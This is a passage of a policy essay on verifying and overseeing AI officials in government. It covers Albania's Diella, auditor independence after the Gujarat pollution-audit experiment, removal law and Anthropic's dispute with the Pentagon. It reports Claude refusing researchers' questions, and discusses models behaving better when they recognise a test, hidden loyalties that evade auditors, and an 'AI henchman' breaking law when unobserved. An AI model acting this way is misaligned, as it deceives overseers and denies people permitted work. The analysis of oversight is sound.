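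Diella's actual work is more modest. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online portal. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, citing the New York Times, reports that Diella helps people apply for public services online. This removes one occasion for bribery, because Albanians used to pay clerks to speed up their documents.

A year after the appointment, Diella's role in procurement was still unclear. According to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the head of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished the technical specifications. Diella has no staff or budget, and the government never named anyone legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who that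 person should be. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that no outsider yet knows whether anyone has trained Diella as an independent system.

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and runs it, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In December 2025 the agency's director general and her deputy were placed under house arrest. The Tirana Times (2025) reported that anti-corruption prosecutors suspected both of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated public procurement. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* describes alleged kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes, and an order to seize more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Neither official faced formal charges in January 2026, but by September, according to El País, prosecutors had formally accused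 the director and two businessmen, though these are still allegations.

There is no sign that anyone used Diella itself to commit fraud. The speaker of the Russian parliament's lower house told a meeting attended by Vladimir Putin that the AI minister had been caught stealing, but Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) traces the story to a Croatian satirical website. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, raised a more serious concern when he asked whether Diella's makers could have set its algorithms to let dubious contracts through or to give the government unreliable data.

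Nothing suggests that they did, but an ordinary Albanian cannot rule it out. The people who decide what Diella pursues have plenty of ambitions and interests, though Diella itself may well have none, as claimed in the video.

The case is weak evidence against verified AI officials, because nobody had verified this one. Rama vouched for the system on the grounds that it was software. The case does show that such an assurance means little when the same agency builds the official, runs it and holds the evidence about it. Prosecutors in a special unit set up in 2019 uncovered the alleged fraud by investigating the humans involved.

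### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best experiment on captured auditors studied pollution audits in Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it over two years with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

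Under the scheme's rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably skipped measurements. The regulator had so little confidence in the reports that its review was mostly a formality.

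The researchers randomly assigned about half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules. They chose the auditor for each of these plants by lottery. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, slightly more than the audit cost. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

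Under the old rules, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, and 29% of audits falsely showed a plant to be within it. Under the new rules, the share of such false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

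Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets of rules and still found the improvement. The same firms reported more truthfully about plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors. This is very close to what Madison wanted from rival offices.

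The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts probably depend on one another. For instance, higher pay without re-checks would leave room for side payments, and re-checks would achieve less if a reputation for leniency still brought in customers. They also caution that the findings may not apply to other sectors.

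### How much of this carries over to AI

I think the experiment is a strong reason to distrust any AI auditor chosen and paid by the developer, even if the auditor could lose its licence. It is weaker evidence that Gujarat's remedy would work for AI.

The re-checks worked because a second engineer with the same equipment could measure how much sulphur dioxide came out of a chimney. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring an AI system's goals. A system that fools one auditor's test may also fool the re-check, in which case a bonus for matching the re-check would pay auditors for making the same mistake.

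A possible way round this is a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. Duflo and colleagues, who mention the proposal, didn't need it because pollution varies by itself. An AI regulator could plant known faults in some models, as *AuditBench* did, and mix them with the real ones it sends out for audit. An auditor who kept passing the faulty models would be incompetent or corrupt, and would lose the work either way.

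Auditors in Gujarat also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could burn less fuel or run its filters harder on the day. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test creates the same problem. A rough equivalent of the unannounced re-check in a benefits office would be to have people re-decide a random sample of the claims the system has already decided, without seeing its answers. That would catch common faults but could easily miss a loyalty that affects one case in a million.

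A lottery needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year. Three outside organisations tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, and a lottery among three would only partly protect the choice of auditor from influence.

The biggest difference is who owns what is being audited. In Gujarat the plants were private and the regulator wanted accurate reports about them, so it made sense to stop the plants from choosing and paying their auditors. When the government runs the AI officials, a central pool under its control would let the audited party choose and pay its own auditors. A pool meant to prevent capture by a developer may therefore make capture by the state easier.

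### Who appoints, pays and removes the auditor

Caputo suggests having several bodies audit the AI systems of American agencies. Each agency would have its own audit unit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the inspectors general would check from outside, perhaps with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. A central office, possibly inside the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), would review the systems that affect people most. He accepts that an agency's own auditors may lack independence or share their colleagues' blind spots.

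| Auditor | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant, by hiring another firm |
| Gujarat auditor, new rules | Researchers, by lottery | A central pool | The regulator, by withdrawing the certificate |
| An agency's own audit unit | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Inspector general of a large department | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | The president |
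| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department | Congress, through the department's budget | The Commerce Department |
| Central review office in OMB | The president or his budget director | Congress, through OMB's budget | The president or his budget director |
| Head of the GAO | The president, with the Senate's consent, after Congress suggests names | Congress | Congress |

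Every American body in the table except the GAO ultimately answers to the president, who also directs the agencies that would use the AI officials.

The companies have also made promises. In September 2026 six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could probably find another auditor. In the same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could see far more than a visitor given a week with the finished model. But the company would still control their access, and unless someone else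 chose and paid them, they would be in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old rules.

Some state legislators have tried to make AI auditors answer to someone other than the developer. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that would take complaints about them. Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so the official licensing the certifiers would not owe the job to the governor. But if developers could choose among several licensed bodies, each body would have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency, which is what went wrong in the Gujarat market.

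### A verifier the president can dismiss

Congress used to protect a body like this from the president by making it a commission, giving its members fixed terms, and letting the president remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, had five members who served seven-year terms, and the Supreme Court upheld the limits on removing them in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935.

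In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two Democratic members. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with him by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president so that the public knows whom to blame. In their view, officers who use that power must answer to him, which they do only if he can dismiss them.

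The Court could cite Madison in support. In 1789 he told Congress that executive officers of every rank should "depend, as they ought, on the President, and the President on the community". But in the same weeks he suggested that the Comptroller of the Treasury, who settled claims on public money, should not be removable purely at the president's will, because the work was partly judicial. He soon dropped the proposal, but an auditor of AI officials looks more like that Comptroller than like a secretary of state.

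Whether Congress can protect the heads of a federal verifier from dismissal now depends on the verifier's powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court counts three things as executive power: making rules that bind private parties, deciding cases inside an agency, and suing in the name of the United States. A verifier that could fine developers or ban their models would almost certainly be using executive power. The president could then dismiss its heads at will, even to stop them from failing a system he liked.

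The Court left some exceptions. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* adds that a president must give a governor notice and a hearing before removing her. But that exception rests on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", and a new AI verifier would have no such history. The majority also said that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power. A body that only inspected systems and published its findings might qualify for this second exception, though the Court did not decide that.

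Only Congress can remove the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), so the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress could not give him the power to execute the law. An American verifier can perhaps be independent of the president, or have the power to switch a system off, but it would be hard to give it both. Congress could instead divide the work, which would create a new separation of powers to supervise officials who were supposed to make the old one unnecessary. A body like the GAO would inspect the system and publish the results, and federal judges, whom the president can't dismiss, would decide whether an agency could keep using it.

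The Congressional Research Service also describes procedural protections that the Court has not questioned, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission can act. Their effect would depend on what happens when the commission does nothing. If an AI official needed a current certificate to work, a president who fired the commissioners would soon lose the use of the AI. If it could work until the commission objected, firing them would let it keep working. Requiring a certificate is much safer against capture, but it also lets a deadlocked commission stop benefit payments. The Service warns that quorum and supermajority rules could keep an agency from acting quickly or at all.

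Even a secure commission would depend on its staff. The Court did not settle how far Congress may protect lower-ranking officers, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may also affect civil service protections. The engineers who run the tests may therefore not know whether they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome result.

### Could rival inspectors end the regress?

There is a good reply to all of this: an AI official, unlike a Senate nominee, can be copied, so rival parties could each question their own copy thousands of times. A government might give identical copies of its benefits system to the opposition party, a disability charity, the appeal tribunal, a university and a competitor of the company that built it. Nobody would have to trust any one of them. If inspectors who badly wanted to find a fault all failed to find one, that would be much stronger evidence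 that the system was sound than a certificate from a firm the ministry had hired.

If each of the five inspectors independently caught half of all bad systems, together they would catch about 97%. If the ministry had secretly captured three of them, the other two would still catch 75%. To be sure of getting a bad system through, the ministry would have to capture all five, including the opposition. Ambition would still counteract ambition, as Madison intended, but among the inspectors, so the AI official would not need any ambition of its own.

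Hostile inspectors also raise false alarms, sometimes on purpose. If each of the five wrongly accused 5% of sound systems, about 23% of sound systems would face at least one accusation. A government can resolve many of these false alarms by requiring evidence that others can reproduce. An inspector who claims that the system refuses people without lawyers would have to publish the test cases, and everyone else could run them on their own copies the same day. Political scandals about human officials are rarely so easy to settle. A claim based on the model's internal calculations would be harder to settle, since experts may disagree about what a pattern means, and a court might have to choose between them.

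A more serious weakness is that political rivals may use the same methods. If all five use the same published tests, their agreement will be little better evidence than one inspector's opinion. Caputo points out that AI overseers could examine every decision a system makes, where human reviewers could only look at a sample. That would help a charity with three employees. But the charity, the party and the university might all rent their overseer from the same company, possibly the one that built the benefits system.

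Rival inspectors would also need access to the model itself, or at least supervised use of it inside sealed hardware. They would need its training records, proof that the copy they examined is the one in service, and a new copy after every update. Most would need public money for computing, under a formula fixed in law so that a minister couldn't cut off an inspector who found a problem.

Secrecy would make checking harder at several points. Developers don't want to give valuable models to their competitors, and training records may contain claimants' medical histories. Caputo proposes that courts use protective orders, which would let a challenger's experts examine a system confidentially, and he argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights. That seems right for a benefits claim, but if an inspector may not publish her test cases, the public can't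 run them.

For some offices, the copies would be dangerous. A company with a copy of the procurement system could rewrite its bid thousands of times until it found wording that won. A tax evader with a copy of the system that selects returns for investigation could do the same with his accounts. A benefits system is less exposed, because testing claims on a copy won't produce a genuine medical record, though it would help someone prepared to forge one. Intelligence and military systems are the hardest case, because governments will usually classify them, sometimes with good reason. Many of the offices where a wrong goal could do the most damage are in intelligence and the military.

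If a ministry gave the opposition an altered copy of the model, or stopped providing copies after an election, a court or legislature outside the ministry's control would have to order it to hand over the correct one. Rival inspection might justify removing many of the checks on individual decisions, especially in benefits work, but it could not justify removing independent courts or a free opposition, because it depends on both.

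## If an AI official is verifiably loyal, to whom is it loyal?

Suppose the rival inspectors (the opposition, the disability charity and the university) all examine the benefits system well and agree that its one stable goal is to carry out the president's instructions. The government asked for an obedient system and the company built one, so this is not a loyalty that some engineer planted in secret. The public now knows what its benefits officers are trying to do, but it has more reason to worry about the president.

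Madison's argument assumes that nobody can reliably tell good officials from bad ones. Rulers have the same difficulty, and it restrains them, because a president who plans something illegal can't be sure which subordinates will refuse to help or will tell a newspaper. Suppose the plan needs 500 officials, and each has only a 1% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 500 go along is about 0.7%. People often take their cue from silent colleagues, so the real chance would be higher. But if all 500 run on one model with the same 1% chance of refusing, the chance they all go along is 99%. A president who has verified that the model is obedient doesn't have to worry about the remaining 1% either.

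### One order, three kinds of official

An AI official could be aligned with its superior's instructions, with the law, or with a set of moral values, and a good audit could confirm any of the three. To see the difference, suppose a president asks Congress to cut disability benefits and loses the vote. He orders the benefits agency to stop paying 200,000 recipients from Friday, although the statute still entitles them to the money.

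A system aligned with its superior's instructions stops the payments. It might first warn the president that he will probably lose in court, but it obeys if he insists. A system aligned with the law keeps paying. One aligned with moral values probably keeps paying too, because stopping would leave sick people unable to pay their rent. But since its reason is moral rather than legal, it could respond differently from the law-aligned system if the order changed.

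| The order | Aligned with its superior | Aligned with the law | Aligned with moral values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop payments that the statute requires | Obeys | Refuses | Probably refuses |
| Cut payments after Congress votes for the cut | Obeys | Obeys | May refuse |
| Pay destitute people whom the statute excludes | Obeys | Refuses | May obey |

If Congress votes for the cut, a system that follows its own moral values may keep paying, overruling the legislature. People who share its values might be glad, but they would be relying on luck, since a system that put low public debt above everything else might have stopped the payments before anyone told it to. Somebody also has to choose the values, which is hard when groups disagree about them. A government that announces it has verified its AI officials should therefore say which kind of alignment it means.

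### What used to slow a president down

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. Four extend what a president can do. Constant AI-driven attacks could keep emergency powers in force permanently, and automated surveillance could let the government enforce every rule against everyone. AI-written messages could drown out critics. Military systems could act too fast and too secretly for Congress to follow. The fifth concerns whether the president's own officials do what he wants.

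The executive branch has nearly 3 million employees, and no president can follow what they all do. Employees can delay an order, misinterpret it or quietly resist it, and often they don't know what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen. Lawyers have argued for two centuries about unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives the president complete control of the executive branch, but Rozenshtein thinks the real limit on that control was always practical.

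A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but AI could remove this limit. Rozenshtein imagines a model called TrumpGPT that learns a president's preferences from his speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would check every memo and recommendation against it. The model could predict his view on wetlands permits or organic food labels and apply it throughout the government. Staff would occasionally show him a sample of its decisions to keep it accurate.

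There is only modest evidence that this has begun. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration office, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation. It later used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Sorting emails is much less than running an agency, though Rozenshtein points out that a tool like this could also be used to look for dissent. The evidence for the legal part of his forecast is stronger. Eight months after he gave it as a lecture, *Trump v. Slaughter* made it easier for presidents to dismiss agency heads, so the practical limits on presidents' control matter more.

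The research agenda on executive-branch AI in Lawfare, which Rozenshtein co-wrote, describes what the country could lose if obedient systems replaced civil servants. The order to stop 200,000 payments illustrates each loss. Human officials might refuse it because the law protects them from punishment for refusing to break it, because a later president's prosecutors might charge them if they obeyed, or because they thought the order was wrong. None of these reasons would apply to an AI system unless somebody built in an equivalent.

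A human official might also leak the order. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq because people inside the government disclosed them, but a government will build its AI systems to keep secrets. Finally, an AI agency could stop the payments overnight, whereas a human agency might need weeks, which would give claimants' lawyers time to ask a judge to block the order. The claimants might win their money back a year later, but some would have lost their homes by then.

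My Lai also shows that human refusal is unreliable. American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers there before the public heard about it. A fair comparison therefore sets AI officials that never refuse against people who sometimes do.

A government also depends on people who aren't officials, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is about this wider dependence. If AI systems did the policing and paperwork and produced most of the wealth that a government taxes, a ruler could ignore a general strike as easily as an official's resignation.

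An AI system that always tries to do what its operators want adds its power to theirs, which is dangerous regardless of American law or who is president. The danger from badly aligned AI should shrink as engineers learn to align it. Obedient AI stays dangerous for as long as it exists, because power can corrupt a good operator and a worse one may come next. If each president had a 5% chance of being willing to abuse such a system, the chance that at least one of the next ten would be willing would be about 40%. A democracy could pass rules about who may use the system and for what, but the system would help a leader who broke them.

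One response is to build AI systems that no single operator controls and that resist anyone who tries to take them over. They would then be less obedient to everyone, including a good president trying to correct their mistakes.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, replies that Rozenshtein has picked the less important use of AI. He expects the larger change to come from information flowing up to the president, rather than from the president's preferences flowing down. He imagines a private model in the Oval Office that draws on classified and public data through separate AI agents, perhaps one each for State, Defense and the Treasury. John F. Kennedy could have consulted such a model alongside his human advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli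 says a president need not follow himself. The Fourth Amendment's limits on surveillance would still apply, and laws on presidential records probably would too.

The two uses would reinforce each other. With only TrumpGPT, a president would control agencies that he barely understood. Adding the private model would let him see what they were doing and direct them. DiNapoli warns that a flattering model could create an echo chamber at the top of government. This is Madison's problem of bad judgement, and obedience makes it worse because a staff that never objects will carry out an honest mistake across the whole government at once.

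### Should officials be able to resist an elected president?

Quiet resistance also blocks lawful orders. Suppose a candidate promises to halve the waiting time for disability decisions and wins the election, but officials who dislike the new procedure keep putting it off. The voters chose the policy but can't remove the officials, and they probably can't even find out who is responsible, since quiet resistance works best when nobody notices it. It also differs from the open resistance between rival offices that Madison wanted.

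Rozenshtein takes a version of this argument from Supreme Court opinions. Only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation, so the president should oversee how the executive branch carries out the laws. On that reasoning, an AI that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would make the bureaucracy as democratic as it could be. Rozenshtein thinks the Court's argument is poor and presents this conclusion as absurd, but the argument has some force. Even the agenda in Lawfare accepts that helping a president carry out his policies has significant benefits, and that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check.

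The democratic argument for loyalty to the president is most convincing when his orders are lawful and concern matters he has decided himself. Voters elect a president to use the powers that the law gives him, but they also elect Congress. If he stops disability payments that Congress refused to cut, he is defying other elected officials, so obeying him is not clearly the democratic choice. The argument is also weaker if TrumpGPT sets the rules for organic food labels by extrapolating from his speeches about farming, because no elected official has decided what those rules should be.

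### Officials that follow the law

Ideally, officials would carry out every lawful order and refuse every unlawful one. This would be much better than general foot-dragging, as some invented figures show. Suppose a president gives 1,000 orders, ten of them unlawful, and human officials block 60% of the unlawful orders and 30% of the lawful ones. They stop six unlawful orders and 297 lawful ones. Their resistance is worthwhile only if an unlawful order does at least about 50 times as much harm as a lawful order does good. An AI official that stopped the same six unlawful orders but refused only 1% of the lawful ones would block about ten lawful orders. Its resistance would be worthwhile even if an unlawful order did only twice as much harm as a lawful one did good.

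In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose officials of this kind. A law-following AI would be loyal to its principal but would refuse to break the law for him. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might harm its principal. A henchman would stop the 200,000 payments if it calculated that the courts would act too late to matter.

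O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI systems without giving them any rights. In government and other high-stakes settings, anyone who wanted to use an AI agent would first have to show that it followed the law. They think this is especially important in government because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. Current models can already read laws in ordinary language, reason about them with some reliability and look up new rulings, whereas many earlier scholars assumed that engineers would have to translate statutes into computer code. The proposal gives priority to central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law rather than demanding perfect obedience to every law, and it might let a system take some legal risks.

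Law-following AI depends heavily on verification, because an AI willing to break the law for the person it serves would also refuse unlawful orders during a test it recognised. Rozenshtein lists law-following AI as a possible remedy, but adds that people still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means.

Another difficulty is that people often disagree about what the law requires, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how a system should handle legal doubt. Suppose the president's lawyers claim that an old emergency statute lets him suspend the payments, the claimants' lawyers disagree, and no court has ruled. If the system deferred to the president's lawyers, he could get almost any order carried out by finding a lawyer to approve it. The agenda in Lawfare raises the concern that presidents increasingly use opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel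 to shield legally doubtful actions. If the system relied on its own reading instead, one model would interpret the law for 10,000 offices, and the company that trained it would have great influence over what the law meant in practice.

The system could also keep paying until a court decided. That seems best when stopping would do damage that a later ruling couldn't repair, but this rule would let anyone with a plausible legal objection delay a lawful policy.

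Waiting for a court helps only if the court is independent. If the president could replace the judges at will, or make law by decree, a law-following AI would be just as useful to him as an obedient one. So law-following officials could not replace the separation of powers, because they need a legislature to make the law and independent judges to interpret it.

But AI officials could also strengthen the separation of powers. One question in the Lawfare agenda is whether engineers could design executive-branch AI to comply automatically with court orders and congressional subpoenas, and to report abuses to Congress. If they could, a president who wanted to defy a judge would first have to replace or retrain his AI officials. If the officials needed a new certificate after every change, other people would have a chance to notice.

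### A refusal written by a company

Anthropic has already tried to give its models something like a civil servant's conscience. In *Claude’s constitution*, the company compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and writes that Claude "should refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways". According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary published by the California Law Review that quotes the passage, this applies even to requests from Anthropic itself.

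If Claude ran the benefits agency, it would have to judge whether the order to stop the payments was an illegitimate attempt to override Congress or just a harsh spending decision. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, so it could decline to stop the payments but should not sabotage the president's efforts to stop them another way. Claude would be closer to an official who refuses openly than to one who deliberately delays.

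Such a refusal might stop an abuse even when a president controlled every agency, and to Anthropic's credit, the rule covers its own requests. But Anthropic trains the model that is supposed to refuse those requests, and the company can rewrite the rule. Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early to make the document hard to amend. That is reasonable for an early draft, but it means the rule restrains Anthropic only while the company wants it to. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the document as an alignment tool and not a source of legal liability. Another article in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, which Anthropic did not set out to do. A company that decided which government orders were legitimate, with no court able to overrule it, would have unchecked power even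 if it used that power well.

A government and an AI company can disagree about how the company's model may be used, as the Defense Department and Anthropic did. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic and three other AI companies signed contracts with the department in July 2025, worth up to $200 million each. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The company said that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violated fundamental rights.

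On 27 February 2026, after the negotiations failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk to national security. He made separate designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both in court.

The courts disagreed. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one,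 so the department can still keep Claude out of its own systems.

The appeals court's reasoning matters for any AI official designed to refuse orders. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority held that this could count as a security risk even if the company had no hostile motive, while the dissenting judge thought the law required one. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion described "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, but the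 court also gave weight to the company's role in training the model and its ability to send updates.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

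Each side has a reasonable complaint about the other's power. A commander needs to know that a system won't stop working during an operation, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide which operations are acceptable. But according to MeriTalk, 17 former national security officials told the court that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation.

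The dispute also shows why a company's refusal is a weak check. Madison wanted officials whose ambition would make them defend their offices, but a company's ambition may push it to give in. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Some consumers did reward it, and Harris and Cho report that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Hegseth's announcement. But one company's refusal restrains a government only until the government finds another supplier, and by May the department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

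Congress could settle the argument by passing a law that allowed or banned these uses. "All lawful uses" would then be subject to the limits Congress chose, whichever company built the system. Courts would still interpret that law, and Steptoe reports that the Washington court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. If other courts did the same, a military AI that faithfully followed the law would often be following the president's reading of it.

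## What has happened when machines were given official tasks?

Benefits agencies have used automated systems for more than a decade. These systems have no ambition, no friends to favour and nothing to gain from a wrong decision, so their record gives a rough idea of whether officials without selfish motives still need outside correction.

Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt are two notorious cases of machines given official tasks. Both mainly applied fixed rules that people had written, so neither was an AI in the sense used here, and nobody had verified any goals. They can show only that a lack of selfish motives does not prevent abuse.

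### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' wage records. If the two didn't match, it sent questions to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for an answer. Many people had stopped using their accounts when their benefits ended and never saw the questions. MiDAS classified their failure to answer as fraud. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and it could collect the money from wages and tax refunds.

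The agency later reviewed its findings up to August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them with no human involvement, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, roughly 44,000 findings were false in under two years. Human involvement may have helped, although the staff may simply have handled different kinds of case. But a 44% error rate is still terrible, and it suggests that adding an employee to an automated process is a weak safeguard if the software has already labelled the claimant a fraud.

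A group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings that August, and a 2017 settlement required it to review the old ones. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state, which agreed to pay $20 million. Claimants had always been able to appeal, but the deadline was short, and some first learned of the accusation when the state seized their tax refunds.

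### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic that harmed people on benefits. They reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's figure. From 2016 an automated system compared those reports with the tax office's record of each person's annual income, spread evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months and correctly reported no income. Averaging gave her an income of A$500 every fortnight of the year, so she appeared to have hidden income while on benefits. She then had to prove that she hadn't, perhaps with payslips from years before.

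Robodebt has no error rate comparable to Michigan's. Officials said in early 2017 that about a fifth of the people they had contacted owed nothing. More seriously, averaging alone could not legally prove a debt, even against someone who did owe money. Bernard Murphy, the federal judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that.

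Several checks failed before court action ended the scheme. In 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging would not be lawful without new legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using the method on everyone else. Few people knew about the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Victoria Legal Aid then took test cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and, days later, conceded one of the cases.

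Each of Carney's rulings corrected one decision but left in place the rule behind hundreds of thousands of others. This matters for any plan to keep appeals as the main check on AI officials. If one model fills 10,000 posts, whoever reviews its decisions needs the power to stop it from repeating an error as well as to correct the individual case.

Whether a better machine would have prevented the harm from Robodebt probably depends on what it was aligned with. A defender of AI officials could argue that MiDAS and Robodebt only show the need for better machines. The law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, if it understood social security law, might plausibly have noticed that annual income doesn't show what someone earned in a given fortnight, and refused to send the letters. But Australian ministers wanted savings from Robodebt, and an official aligned with its superior's instructions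 would probably have delivered them. The pressure that caused the harm came from the people who set the task, so it made little difference that the system carrying it out had no ambition.

### How much official work AI does now

The United States publishes the most detailed count of AI in government. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the inventory the Office of Management and Budget released in April 2026 lists 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, up 105% in a year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, because it counts 41 agencies and starts from a higher figure for 2024. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the uses, about half.

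Agencies labelled 445 of the uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. The label now covers systems whose output is the "principal basis" for an outcome. A similar label in 2024 also covered systems that significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded since 2024, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the system was not the principal basis for a decision. On that reasoning, an agency could avoid the label by having an employee approve each output, though judging by Michigan's 44%, such approval may achieve little.

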